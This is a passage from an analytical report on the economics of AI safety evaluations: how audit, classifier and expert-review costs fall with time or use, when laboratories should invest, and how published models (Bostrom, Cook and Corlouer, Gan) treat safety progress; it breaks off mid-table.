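Using the tools should also make them cheaper. Each round of audits produces false alarms, and evaluators can rewrite the grading instructions to avoid them. They also learn which scenarios never reveal anything. These improvements require someone to study the results, so audits don't teach evaluators much if nobody reads the transcripts. A forecaster would do better to count only the audits that someone has reviewed.

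Evaluators can also make a test cheaper by measuring less. PaperBench has a version that grades an agent's code without running it. According to Hugging Face, this version halves the cost of running the agent and cuts the cost of grading by 85 percent. It may suit a laboratory with a small budget, but it is a different test, so its lower price doesn't mean the original test has become cheaper.

For safeguards that run on every query, developers can express cost as a percentage of the product's other computing costs. This helps separate improvements in safety tools from outside progress, such as cheaper computing. Suppose a product spends $1 million a month on computing and a classifier adds 10 percent, or $100,000. If computing becomes half as expensive, the classifier costs $50,000 but still adds 10 percent. If engineers then make the classifier do the same screening with a fifth of the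 computation, it adds only 2 percent, or $10,000. A fall in the percentage therefore reflects more efficient classifiers, provided they catch as much as before and the product's own model hasn't become more expensive to run.

Even then, we can't tell from the percentage whether the improvement came from use. A classifier in a popular product screens an enormous number of queries, and its mistakes can be used to train a better one. But engineers could also shrink the classifier through research on a fixed set of examples. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to compare classifiers trained with and without data from earlier use. The comparison should also include false alarms, since an annoyed customer or a manual review can cost far more than the computation.

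### Why expert review may stay expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking AI systems' work will stay expensive while the work itself becomes cheap. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge push the cost of automating a task down exponentially, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. They use this to explain why the first popular AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. As AI systems take on longer tasks, more of their work becomes cheap to produce but too expensive to check.

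Safety audits illustrate this problem. If an automated audit generates 1,000 conversations, software flags 20 of them, and an expert spends 15 minutes on each at $100 an hour, review costs $500. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the laboratory can run 10,000 conversations for the same computing budget, but it then has 200 flagged conversations to review, which costs $5,000. The audit is more thorough, but review is now most of its cost, even though the price of reviewing each conversation hasn't changed.

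Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to do the review creates false confidence when the reviewing model has the same blind spots as the model it checks. This is a concern for automated audits, especially if one company's model grades another model from the same family. AI review could still be useful, because experts could grade a random sample of transcripts to measure how often the software misses something. That would cost much less than having them read every transcript. For rare failures, though, the sample has to be large, which removes much of the saving.

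The paper also describes two ways in which automation could make experts scarcer. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer experts later. Senior staff help train the systems that replace them by writing down what they know. For a learning curve, losing routine work means two measures of experience can move in opposite directions. A team that used to read 1,000 transcripts a year might now run 10,000 automated conversations and read 200. Its total number of audits would grow much faster than before, but its staff would get only a fifth of the practice.

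Catalini and colleagues present a theory, and its central assumption is open to challenge. Human time is limited, but better tools can let an expert check more in an hour, so the cost of verification can still fall. A program that summarises a long agent run and flags suspicious steps might cut the review from an hour to ten minutes. They recommend investing in such tools. Their argument is strongest for judgements that no tool can speed up much, such as whether a plausible plan for a biological experiment would work in a laboratory. A cautious budget would assume that hours per review fall slowly and allow for rising wages, instead of applying the computing price trend to the whole audit.

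### When experience loses its value

Aircraft makers forgot part of what they had learned, and safety evaluators have more reasons to. Wright's law can allow for this if each year takes away a share of past experience. Let E be the experience that is still useful, q the number of runs a year and δ the rate at which experience loses value:

dE/dt = q − δE

c = c₀ (E/E₀)^(−b)

When δ = 0, this formula is ordinary Wright's law. The table uses the formula to show the unit cost, three years from now, of the $10,000 evaluation from earlier. That evaluation has a learning exponent of 0.5 and a total of 1,000 runs, which has doubled every year. A δ of 0.5 means 39 percent of experience becomes useless within a year.

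| Use over the next three years | No loss of experience | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total runs keep doubling yearly | $3,536 | $3,536 |
| Annual runs stay at 693 | $5,699 | $6,939 |
| Total runs quadruple yearly | $1,250 | $1,112 |
| Testing stops | $10,000 | $21,170 |

While total runs keep doubling, useful experience doubles too, so the loss has no effect on the price. Forecasters therefore can't use a record of steady growth to estimate how fast experience loses value. The loss affects the price when growth slows. With flat use, new runs eventually only replace what the evaluators forget, and the price never falls below $6,474. In the surge, the price is slightly lower than it would be without forgetting, because recent runs make up more of the useful total. The figure for a complete stop is probably too high for most tools, since code and records survive a pause better than staff knowledge.

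Saturation is one reason for the loss. As models improve, they solve nearly all the tasks, so the test stops distinguishing between them. By the p(1 − p) formula, a task that 95 percent of agents solve provides about a fifth as much information as one that half of them solve, so evaluators need roughly five times as many such tasks to learn the same amount. Past results also lose value. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend regularly using data from newer models to choose new questions. Ndzomga found that a selection of agent tasks got worse within three and a half months as new agents arrived, and that a large jump in capability can make such a selection useless faster than gradual change does.

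Leaks destroy a test's value differently, because using the test can cause them. Every public run increases the risk that the questions will end up in training data, and sharing full transcripts increases it further. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no hidden set of tasks to guard against this, and five more had an inadequate one. In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had to remove one of its scaffolds after log analysis revealed leaked data. For evaluators of dangerous capabilities, publishing detailed results therefore involves a trade-off that ordinary benchmark operators can mostly ignore. It makes the next test cheaper, but it may shorten the time for which the test is worth running.

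Some past use of a benchmark turns out to have been worth little because the benchmark was faulty. On the original version of one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. Ndzomga cites a finding that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let agents succeed without the intended skill or gave credit for wrong answers. When evaluators discover such a fault, they have to discard the old scores or pay to rerun the agents. Rerunning 33 agents on the small version of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $5,400 at the median price, and more in practice because a few agents are very expensive. Finding a fault through use improves the test but does not lower its price.

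Losses of this kind often come all at once, when evaluators replace a test. If a fraction φ of experience carries over to the new test, unit cost rises by a factor of φ^(−b). With φ = 0.25 and b = 0.5, it doubles. If useful experience quadruples between replacements and each replacement wipes out three-quarters of it, unit cost falls while each test is in use but returns to the same level with each new test, however large b is. Shared software reduces the loss because it carries over, whereas results for individual questions mostly don't.

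### Whose use counts?

The cost of each part of a safety tool depends on a different kind of experience, so no single count of experience works for the whole tool. The table gives a rough judgement for each part, based on the evidence above.

| Part of the cost | Use that could lower it | Likely main source of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | All AI use and chip production | Outside progress |
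| Choice of questions | Different models with published answers | Research, plus a limited gain from use |
| Test software | Runs by everyone who shares the code | Research and use |
| Transcript review | Transcripts read by the same team | Use and better tools |
| Classifiers | Queries screened, if developers study the mistakes | Research and outside progress |
| Expert baselines | Very little | None, since cost follows wages |

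If the cumulative-use model counts all the AI queries in the world as experience, it is in practice a time trend for safety evaluators, as it is for chips. Counting only one laboratory's runs means a single large order can double the laboratory's experience, but the forecast then ignores everything it learns from others. The total number of runs across the field is a reasonable compromise when software is shared and results are published. With shared learning, a laboratory's testing also lowers costs for its competitors, which weakens its incentive to pay for more.

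What counts as a unit of use can matter as much as whose use is counted. Suppose a laboratory has run each agent in a group once on each task, then increases this to eight runs to measure reliability. Total runs rise eightfold, so Wright's law with b = 0.5 projects a 65 percent fall in unit cost. But the extra runs only make the existing results less noisy. Choosing informative tasks depends on experience with different agents, and the number of agents hasn't changed.

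Estimating a learning curve for safety tooling would require a record of use and cost over several years, with the content of the test held constant. Ndzomga proposes that every leaderboard publish a simple file listing the agent, task, outcome, scaffold, model and date of each run. Researchers could use these files to count use in several ways, but the proposed format has no column for cost. If it also included the computing bill and staff hours, researchers could estimate a separate learning exponent for each.

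The Holistic Agent Leaderboard may offer an early test, because its operators have paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. If a valid result costs much less when they resume, after adjusting for cheaper computing, the saving will have come from engineering work during a period of little new use, when Wright's law would have projected almost no change in cost.

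## How does the choice of model change the best time to invest?

If costs fall with time, a laboratory saves money by postponing safety work whose results it doesn't need yet, but if they fall only with use, postponing everything saves nothing, because the price stays the same until somebody runs the tests. Ouassou and colleagues describe the same problem in energy planning software. With time-based costs, an algorithm may put off all investment for a decade, while with use-based costs, a new technology gets no cheaper unless someone invests in it.

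The choice of forecasting model matters only for work that can wait. A test that decides whether an AI model is safe to release has to happen before the release, even if it would cost less next year. But laboratories and funders have some freedom to choose when to build a new test suite, pay for expert baselines or audit AI models that are already in use.

### Two rules for deciding when to start

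Under the time-based model, a test is worth running now only if having the result early is worth more than the saving from waiting. Waiting a year saves c₀(1 − exp(−m)), plus a year's interest on the money. For the $10,000 evaluation whose price falls by 29 percent a year, waiting saves $2,929 in the first year, $2,071 in the second, then $1,464, $1,036 and $732, ignoring interest. The saving shrinks because each year's 29 percent is taken from a lower price. If each year without the result costs the laboratory $1,000, it should wait four years and buy the test for $2,500, because waiting a fifth year would save less than $1,000.

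Under the cumulative-use model, today's price overstates the cost of a test because each run lowers the unit cost of later ones. The laboratory should subtract these future savings, called the shadow value of experience, from the price and run the test if its benefit exceeds the remainder.

The shadow value follows from Wright's law. One extra run today raises experience by one for every later run. At experience Q, that lowers the unit cost by b c(Q)/Q. If q is the number of runs a year, r the discount rate and T the length of the planning period, the savings add up to

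λ = ∫₀ᵀ exp(−rt) × [b c(Q)/Q] × q dt

Without discounting, r is zero. Since q dt is just the increase in Q, the integral becomes today's unit cost minus the unit cost at the end of the period:

λ = c(Q₀) − c(Q_T)

Subtracting this from today's price leaves c(Q_T). Spence (1981) reached this result in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, showing that a firm that doesn't discount the future should treat every unit as if it cost as much as the last one it will make. This is because an extra run today moves every later run one place further down the learning curve, so the total bill grows only by the price of one more run at the end.

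For the $10,000 evaluation, with b = 0.5 and a three-year plan, the full cost of a run today is $3,536 if experience keeps doubling every year, $5,699 if annual runs stay constant, and $10,000 if testing stops. The shadow value therefore depends on forecast use, and a laboratory that expects nobody to run the test again has no reason to pay for the learning. A 10 percent discount rate has a smaller effect, lowering the shadow value from $6,464 to $5,728 in the doubling case.

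### A hundred campaigns over two years

Suppose a laboratory has run 100 test campaigns, each a full round of testing on one model, and needs to run 100 more within two years. A campaign costs $10,000 in the first year. A learning exponent of 0.5 and a price decline of 29 percent a year fit past prices equally well. The laboratory doesn't discount future costs, and lessons from the first year lower the price only in the second.

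On the time-based model, a campaign costs $7,071 in year two, so the laboratory should wait and pay $707,000 for all 100. On the cumulative-use model, running x campaigns in year one gives a total cost of

10,000x + 10,000(100 − x)(1 + x/100)^(−0.5)

The total cost is lowest, at $907,000, when x is about 43. The first early campaign lowers the year-two price by about $50 for each of the remaining 99 campaigns, saving roughly $5,000. After 43 early campaigns, one more would lower the price by only $29 for each of the remaining 57, saving about $1,700. This barely covers the extra $1,638 it costs to run that campaign now for $10,000 instead of next year for $8,362.

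| Plan | Total if cost falls with time | Total if cost falls with use |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 in year two | $707,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 43 in year one, 57 in year two | $833,000 | $907,000 |
| All 100 in year one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the cumulative-use model is correct, waiting costs the laboratory $93,000 more than starting early, because the price is unchanged in year two. If the calendar-time model is correct, starting early costs $126,000 more than waiting. Starting early therefore has the lower expected cost only if the laboratory is at least 57 percent confident in the cumulative-use model.

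It could also hedge by running fewer than 43 campaigns early. If it gives the two models equal odds, running 14 in year one minimizes the expected cost, but saves only about $7,000 compared with waiting, on an expected bill of about $850,000. If it gives the cumulative-use model less than about a 37 percent chance, running even one campaign early raises the expected cost.

These figures assume that evaluators can run 100 campaigns in a year without raising the price. If a rush to hire specialists raised that year's price by 20 percent, waiting would cost $849,000 under the time-based model, slightly more than the split plan. Limited capacity can therefore justify starting early even if use does not lower the price.

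### What early results are worth

In the example so far, a result in year two is worth as much as one in year one. Now suppose each year-one result brings an extra benefit, for instance because developers can fix a flaw a year sooner. The table shows the best number of campaigns to run in year one.

| Benefit of each early result | Time-based model | Cumulative-use model |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 43 |
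| $1,000 | 0 | 58 |
| $2,000 | 0 | 77 |
| $3,000 or more | 100 | 100 |

On the time-based model, the best number of campaigns to run in year one jumps from none to all 100 when the benefit of running each one early reaches $2,929, the saving from waiting. On the cumulative-use model, the number rises steadily with the benefit and reaches 100 at the same threshold. The thresholds match because the last campaign moved into year one has no later campaigns to make cheaper, and by then its year-two price would be $7,071 on either model. They match exactly only if the programme doubles the laboratory's experience.

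The choice of forecasting model therefore stops mattering once early results are valuable enough. If a campaign has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw that would do $500,000 of damage in a year, running it now is worth $5,000 more than running it a year later, so the laboratory should run it now. Benefits of that size seem quite plausible for safety work on AI models that many people already use.

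The threshold is higher for work that consists mostly of computation. If the price of a fixed benchmark score keeps falling fivefold a year, waiting a year saves $8,000 of a $10,000 bill. This works only if the result will still be useful next year and a cheaper model can do the job. A laboratory could reasonably postpone a large automated search through old transcripts, but not the testing of a new flagship model, which it may have replaced by next year.

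### What climate economists found

Climate policy raises the same timing problem on a larger scale. To stay within a limit on total carbon emissions, the world has to cut emissions by a certain amount, but it can make more of those cuts now or more of them later. According to the IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, models with exogenous technology, which gets better or cheaper regardless of policy, imply waiting for better technologies, while letting policy influence technology usually raises the benefits of early action. The panel also notes that the policy implications of the two approaches, at least in simplified form, could differ greatly in several respects.

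The best timing also depends on the source of the learning. Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, derived that when knowledge comes from research, the best plan postpones some abatement. When knowledge comes from abatement itself, through learning by doing, the best plan may shift abatement earlier or later.

The research result also applies to safety tools. Suppose that spending $100,000 on engineers in year one would cut the price of a campaign from $10,000 to $7,000 in year two. A laboratory that ran 100 campaigns in year two would pay $800,000 in total, including the engineering, and each campaign it ran in year one instead would cost $3,000 more. It should therefore start the engineering in year one and postpone the tests. A time trend fitted to past prices can hide the fact that waiting saves money only if somebody does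 the research in the meantime.

Learning by doing favours early abatement because the experience lowers later costs, but those lower costs are also a reason to wait. In Goulder and Mathai's simulations, the net effect on timing was very weak. The effect on cost was larger, at least when the goal was to meet a fixed limit on carbon dioxide as cheaply as possible. The cost effect was typically much smaller when the goal was also to choose how much to abate by weighing costs against benefits. In both cases, policy-induced progress lowered the best carbon tax throughout.

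Schwoon and Tol give learning by doing a bigger role. They agree that its effect on early abatement is ambiguous in theory, but report that it strongly increases early abatement in a wide range of simulations. They mention exceptions in a model by Rasmussen, where learning by doing slightly reduced near-term abatement, and in a 2004 study by Alan Manne and Richard Richels.

The assumptions in *Reducing CO2 Abatement Costs* (Manne and Richels, 2002) suggest how learning could have a modest effect. Carbon-free electricity from a new technology starts at 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, but only part of that price falls with experience, by 20 percent with each doubling of capacity. That part is 4 cents in a pessimistic version of the technology and 6 cents in an optimistic one. The remaining 5.5 or 3.5 cents declines by just 0.5 percent a year, as do the costs of most competing technologies.

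A new American coal plant in the same model produces electricity for about 4.1 cents. The pessimistic version can't compete with that on price alone, however much is built. The optimistic version needs nearly 11 doublings to match it, or about 1,600 times its starting capacity, ignoring the 0.5 percent yearly decline. The first doubling lowers its total price by 13 percent rather than 20. Manne and Richels also discount costs at 5 percent a year, so a dollar saved in 50 years is worth less than 9 cents today.

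According to the IPCC, a 2004 study found that when climate policy itself induces technological progress, reducing emissions costs less and larger reductions are justified than when progress happens independently of policy. Those larger reductions don't necessarily have to come earlier. Similarly, cheaper AI safety tests can justify more testing over five years, but not necessarily more in the first year.

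Later work suggests that the choice of model matters more than Goulder and Mathai's simulations imply. Coppens (2024) surveyed the main models that inform climate policy and found that autonomous progress and learning by doing are the most popular ways to represent technical change. When Coppens put different representations into one common model, the best climate policy differed greatly between them, both for meeting a fixed target and for weighing costs against benefits.

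These climate models all cover decades, and a power plant may run for 40 years. Safety tools can become obsolete within months, so the climate results are useful mainly for the mechanisms they reveal, and their numbers don't carry over to safety tools.

### Why learning from use can still favour waiting

In the two-year example, starting early paid off under the cumulative-use model only because evaluators took a year to absorb lessons. If they instead apply each lesson to the very next campaign, the 101st campaign costs slightly less than $10,000, the 200th costs $7,071, and all 100 together cost $828,000. That total stays the same however the laboratory divides the campaigns between the years, because each campaign's cost depends only on how many came before it.

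With immediate learning, any positive discount rate therefore favours delay. At 5 percent a year, running everything in year two costs $789,000 in today's money, compared with $808,000 for the 43/57 split. How soon lessons become usable can matter as much as how large they are. An engineer who fixes a broken script in March benefits from the fix in April. Redesigning a test suite after studying a full round of results takes longer, so an early first round makes more sense there.

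*Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) finds that the form of the learning equation also affects timing. Learning can either subtract a fixed amount from the cost of each unit of abatement or multiply the whole cost curve by a shrinking factor. The multiplicative form, which is common in the literature, leads to later abatement and a lower initial carbon tax. This is probably because it also flattens the curve. If each extra unit of abatement in a year is more expensive than the last, a flatter curve makes it less expensive to delay abatement and do a lot of it at once.

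The cost per safety audit can also rise when a laboratory wants many audits in the same month, because it has to pay overtime or hire less suitable people. Automation could lower both the price of an ordinary audit and the premium for a rushed one. A laboratory that expects the premium to shrink has less reason to spread its testing over several years.

Uncertainty is another reason to delay. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, note that for a single firm with a single technology, learning by doing makes investment hard to reverse and so creates an incentive to postpone it. The firm can't recover money spent on moving down a learning curve if the product turns out to be unnecessary, and by waiting it may find this out before it spends the money.

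For safety tools, the main danger is probably that a new test will make lessons from the old one useless. If there is a 39 percent chance of this each year, the three-year shadow value in the example where experience doubles yearly drops from $6,464 to $3,771. A laboratory in that position should invest first in lessons that would still apply after a change of test, such as how to run agents reliably.

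Early use can also be valuable as an experiment. Way and colleagues mention work by Mazzola and McCardle in which producing more both lowers costs and gives the producer a better estimate of how fast it learns. Similarly, if the laboratory in the two-year example runs 14 campaigns in year one, a year-two price near $9,400 would favor the cumulative-use model, and one near $7,100 would favor the time-based model. That information would come too late for the first 100 campaigns but would help in planning the next 100, provided that ordinary price fluctuations don't obscure the difference.

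### Choosing between competing tools

A funder with two audit tools has to decide where to invest as well as when. Suppose both cost $10,000 per audit, evaluators have run each 100 times, and the funder needs 200 more audits. With b = 0.5 and one average price for the whole period, as in Way and colleagues' model, splitting the audits equally lowers the cost of both tools to $7,071 per audit. Using only one tool for all 200 lowers its cost to $5,774 per audit and saves about $260,000 in total. If cost falls only with time, splitting the audits adds no cost.

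Concentration is risky because the chosen tool may turn out worse than expected. Way and colleagues study this trade-off with two technologies whose costs follow Wright's law with random shocks. A buyer who must purchase a fixed total quantity minimises the expected total cost plus a penalty for its variance, and the penalty is larger for a more risk-averse buyer.

A buyer who doesn't mind risk puts everything into one technology, while a very cautious buyer uses both. Between these extremes, two very different plans can have almost equal value, each relying mostly on a different technology. In the researchers' main example, the two technologies start with the same cost and experience, and one has a learning exponent of 0.5. If the other's exponent is about 0.7, the best plan is roughly an 80:20 split, but an error of 0.02 in that exponent is enough to change which technology should get the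 80 percent.

Nobody can measure a safety tool's learning exponent that precisely, since even solar's 40-year record leaves a much wider margin of error. Near the switching point, both plans are about equally good, so picking the wrong one does little harm in the model. In practice, though, a small revision to the forecast could seem to justify abandoning one tool for the other, even though the expected gain is tiny.

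This instability disappears when there is no learning. The problem then becomes the ordinary one of choosing financial assets, where buying a share doesn't make it a better investment and the best mix changes gradually as estimates change. The instability also disappears when planned use is small compared with past use. For example, a laboratory about to add 50 runs to a tool that has already been run 10,000 times can largely ignore its own effect on the price.

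Expected demand also determines whether a newer technology is worth investing in. Way and colleagues compare a mature technology with a newer one that costs twice as much but whose cost falls more with each doubling of cumulative production (an exponent of 0.2, against 0.15 for the mature technology). The mature technology has 100 times as much past production. If future demand is less than 20 times the newer technology's past production, the best plan is to buy only the mature technology, however cautious the buyer is. At higher demand, the best plan can be to buy mostly or only the newer one.

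This produces lock-in at the level of individual buyers. A new audit tool might be the better choice for the whole field while each laboratory, considering only its own modest needs, sensibly stays with the old one. A joint order from several laboratories could make switching worthwhile even if the tools stayed the same. But planners can also get locked in. Way and colleagues cite a model by Cowan in which even a planner who experiments optimally eventually settles on one technology, and early bad luck can make it the wrong one.

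The best plan also depends on the discount rate. With two periods and low risk aversion, all purchases go to the newcomer when the rate is 0.1 per period and none do when it is 1. The researchers suggest treating a period as 30 to 40 years, which makes these rates about 0.3 and 3 percent a year. In one intermediate case, the best plan is to buy only the mature technology in the first period and only the newcomer in the second, another example of delay in a model where use lowers costs.

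Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for safety tools. It treats the technologies as perfect substitutes, but human red-teamers and automated audits find different problems, so using both can be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to cost. It also mostly assumes that cost shocks are independent, but two audit tools that run on the same chips and AI models will often get cheaper or more expensive together. Way and colleagues show that such correlation makes diversification less useful as protection against high costs.

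Learning that carries over between tools weakens the case for concentration. *FTT:Power* (Mercure, 2012), a model of the world's power sector, uses a table of weights to set how much experience with each technology counts towards the others. In the two-tool example, concentration lowers the price of an audit by 18 percent if no lessons carry over, by 7 percent if half do, and not at all if they all do.

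### Why single developers underinvest

When lessons spread between laboratories, each one receives only part of the savings that its testing creates. For the evaluation with a three-year shadow value of $6,464, a laboratory that will run a tenth of all future evaluations gets a tenth of the savings, or $646. After subtracting savings, a run today costs that laboratory $9,354 and the field as a whole $3,536. The laboratory will therefore skip a run worth $6,000 to it, for example, even though the field would gain from that run.

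If ten laboratories in the two-year example need ten campaigns each, share all their lessons, and care only about their own bills, nine of them will run one campaign in year one and the tenth will run none. The field then runs 9 early campaigns instead of 43 and pays $962,000 instead of $907,000, because each laboratory would rather the others pay to bring the price down.

Gillingham and Stock (2018) similarly argue that government incentives for solar panels and electric cars raised demand, which encouraged learning by doing and technical improvement, and that manufacturers captured only part of the benefit. Such effects can sometimes justify policies that look expensive when judged only by their immediate results. Each electric car purchase also increases demand for charging stations, which make later purchases more attractive. A shared testing framework may work similarly if more users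 lead more engineers to write tests for it.

A subsidy can close the gap between the laboratory's cost and the field's. In this example, it would start at $5,818 a run, which is the nine-tenths of the shadow value that goes to others, and shrink to about $1,300 after two years as the price fell. Mercure describes a similar pattern for energy, in which new technologies need research funding and subsidies until they become competitive. After that, sales and learning can reinforce each other without them.

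Mandates also create use, but the laboratories pay for it. A regulator can justify a mandate even if use never makes testing cheaper, because a dangerous model harms people outside the company that built it, and a laboratory may therefore undervalue early results. Climate economists likewise separate the damage that emissions cause from the knowledge that innovators give away. In a 2004 report for Pew, an American policy organisation, Goulder concludes that climate policy needs both direct limits or charges on emissions and support for technology. The report adds that studies differ on the best timing but agree that some abatement had to begin right away.

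One policy can partly substitute for the other. The IPCC's comparison of models includes Rosendahl's extension of Goulder and Mathai's model, in which the best carbon tax is higher when learning spills over to others. By the same logic, a regulator without money for subsidies might require somewhat more testing than the direct benefits justify. This would make sense only if evaluators learned something from the extra tests that other laboratories could use, which is unlikely if each company keeps its methods and results secret.

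The case for both subsidies and mandates is weaker if the analyst has overestimated the learning exponent by attributing autonomous progress to use. With the corrected figures from earlier, b = 0.21 and h = 0.20, the three-year shadow value falls from $6,464 to $2,734, and the right initial subsidy falls from $5,818 to about $2,460 a run. In the two-year example, the cheapest plan becomes running all 100 campaigns in year two, for $819,000. A laboratory that trusted b = 0.5 and ran 43 of them in year one would spend $44,000 more than necessary.

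The error is more expensive under a mandate that makes experience quadruple every year. A regulator who believed b = 0.5 would expect three years of testing to cost $140 million. It would actually cost $211 million with the corrected figures, and $288 million if use had no effect on cost. Ouassou and colleagues found that the uncertainty in published learning rates for energy technologies is often as large as the rates themselves, so errors of this size are quite possible even for technologies with long records. A mandate that prevents $288 million of harm would be worth its cost in all three cases, but one that is worthwhile only if testing costs $140 million relies on b being 0.5, and nobody has measured b.

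## What do published models of AI safety investment assume about learning?

Several researchers have modelled when and how much to invest in AI safety, and none of their models assumes by default that past safety research makes later research cheaper. In one model, AI gets safer as time passes. In another, safety depends on how much a funder spends, and in a third it depends on both time and effort. Other models cover a different kind of learning, in which people find out whether a technology is dangerous.

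These models track safety knowledge (whatever makes a catastrophe less likely) or what people know about a danger, rather than the unit cost of safety tools. A cheaper tool would still matter because the same budget would pay for more safety work, though a laboratory may learn much less from a second audit than from the first. As with unit costs, the modeller must choose whether progress comes from time, effort or a mixture of the two. But the rates at which costs fall can't be reused as rates of safety improvement. A tool that gets 20 percent cheaper each year doesn't make AI 20 percent safer each year, and an evaluation that finds a danger reduces it only if somebody acts on the result.

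### Progress with time

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people alive today should want to wait before someone launches an AI far more capable than humans. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die of other causes in the meantime. In the simplest version of the model, the average person has 40 years left to live. A failed launch kills everyone, while a successful one raises the average to 1,400 years because better medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

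The risk of failure falls by a constant percentage a year, and spending on safety doesn't appear in the model. This is the time-based model applied to risk instead of cost:

p(t) = p₀ exp(−kt)

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and k is the speed of safety progress. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). To maximise their expected years of life, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

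p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

and launch at once if it is already lower. Solving the model for a range of speeds gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 80% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 81% | None | None |
| 3% | 44% | 19.8 years | None |
| 10% | 19% | 13.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 25% | 8% | 8.1 years | 3.3 years |
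| 50% | 3% | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |

Bostrom finds that intermediate-to-slow progress produces the longest delays, and the table shows the same pattern. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. If it is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to stop waiting. But what counts as intermediate depends on the starting risk. When the risk starts at 80 percent, the wait is longest if the risk falls by about 2.5 percent a year. When it starts at 20 percent, the wait is longest if the risk falls by about 25 percent a year.

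The best delay therefore depends heavily on both the speed of progress and whose lives are counted. Bostrom considers only people alive now, and notes earlier work showing that much longer delays can be best for someone who also counts future generations.

A more detailed version lets the rate of progress vary. Safety researchers make moderate progress until the dangerous system exists, because they can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they can study the real system, progress is very fast for weeks or months and still fast for about another year. It then slows to roughly its earlier pace for several years, and after that becomes very slow. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once the system exists, and in some scenarios to develop it sooner than planned so that the fast progress can begin. This advice depends almost entirely on the assumed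 burst of progress. A funder who accepts it would save money for tests on the finished system instead of spending it to perfect tests on earlier ones.

Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. Evaluators run a new test each time safety work cuts the remaining risk by another 20 percent, and a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. Cutting the risk from 50 percent to 10 percent therefore allows about seven tests. These tests can expose a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, since such systems pass each test 90 and 80 percent of the time. The number of tests depends on safety progress, so the planner can't run extra tests to get a clearer answer.

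### Progress with spending

In the model of Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, time alone produces no safety research. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can.) A single funder spends money on research and on influence over AI developers, and saves the rest. The stock of research R changes at the rate

dR/dt = x^η R^α + λR

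where x is yearly research spending. The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish within a year, α determines whether past research makes new research cheaper, and λ is negative if old research loses value. The default values are η = 0.3, α = 0 and λ = −0.03. Doubling the budget therefore adds 23 percent more research a year, and about 3 percent of the existing stock becomes useless each year.

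With α = 0, past spending doesn't make later work cheaper. Cook and Corlouer expected a larger field to attract better people and to split its problems into parts that more teams could work on. But newcomers would also have more to read, and progress might come to depend on a few hard problems. They were unsure which effects would be stronger, so they left α at zero. A positive α acts like Wright's law, with the research stock as the measure of experience. At α = 0.5 and a fixed yearly budget, each doubling of the stock would cut the cost of new research by 29 percent.

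The default settings do include this kind of effect for influence. Doubling the funder's influence makes the same spending 23 percent more effective, for example because a good reputation creates opportunities. But influence also loses about 22 percent of its value each year, and competition makes it more expensive.

Cook and Corlouer tentatively conclude that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year on reducing risks from AI, and up to 35 percent in some cases. They estimate that funders now spend at most 3 percent. The main results set α to zero, so learning from past work can't be the reason for this advice. One reason to spend early is that returns diminish so quickly within each year that a funder can't make up for lost years by spending more later. Spending ten times the usual research budget in one year produces only twice as much research as a normal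 year, while spreading the same money over ten years produces ten times as much.

The best spending rate also depends heavily on when AGI is expected to arrive. If making AI safe is moderately difficult, the best average rate for the 2020s is about 30 percent of capital a year with a median arrival date of 2030, about 12 percent with 2040, and about 10 percent with 2050. Cook and Corlouer also tested α at 0.5 and −0.5, and both values raised the best rate. They had expected an increase when past research makes new research cheaper, but couldn't yet explain the increase when past research makes new research more expensive.

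All the inputs are guesses from October 2022. Cook, who supplied them, reports spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The estimate of available money relied on there being $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

The model also leaves out research that other people pay for. Cook and Corlouer expect this omission to be its biggest weakness, especially if AGI is far off. If outsiders produce most safety research, the funder's own schedule hardly matters, and progress looks to the funder much as it does in Bostrom's model.

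### Progress with both

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, combines the two sources of progress. A laboratory divides its computing among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its AI more powerful. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly every intellectual task. Safety knowledge S makes every later AI model less dangerous. At a given capability and pace of development, the monthly danger of losing control of AI is proportional to exp(−S). Knowledge grows at the rate

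dS/dt = σ(F) y(s)

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ)(s/s₀)^α

Here F is capability and s is the share of computing that goes to safety research, normally s₀ = 5 percent. The function σ(F) gives the speed of learning at that normal share, and y(s) adjusts it when the share changes. The parameter ψ is the fraction of normal learning that needs no dedicated computing. If ψ is 1, only time matters, and if ψ is 0, all learning requires dedicated computing. The exponent α sets how quickly returns to computing diminish and is not the same as Cook and Corlouer's α.

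Gan sets both ψ and α to 0.5. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent then speeds up learning by 0.5 × (√2 − 1), or 21 percent. In the table, α stays at 0.5 and ψ varies.

| ψ | Effect of doubling the safety share | Learning speed if all computing goes to safety |
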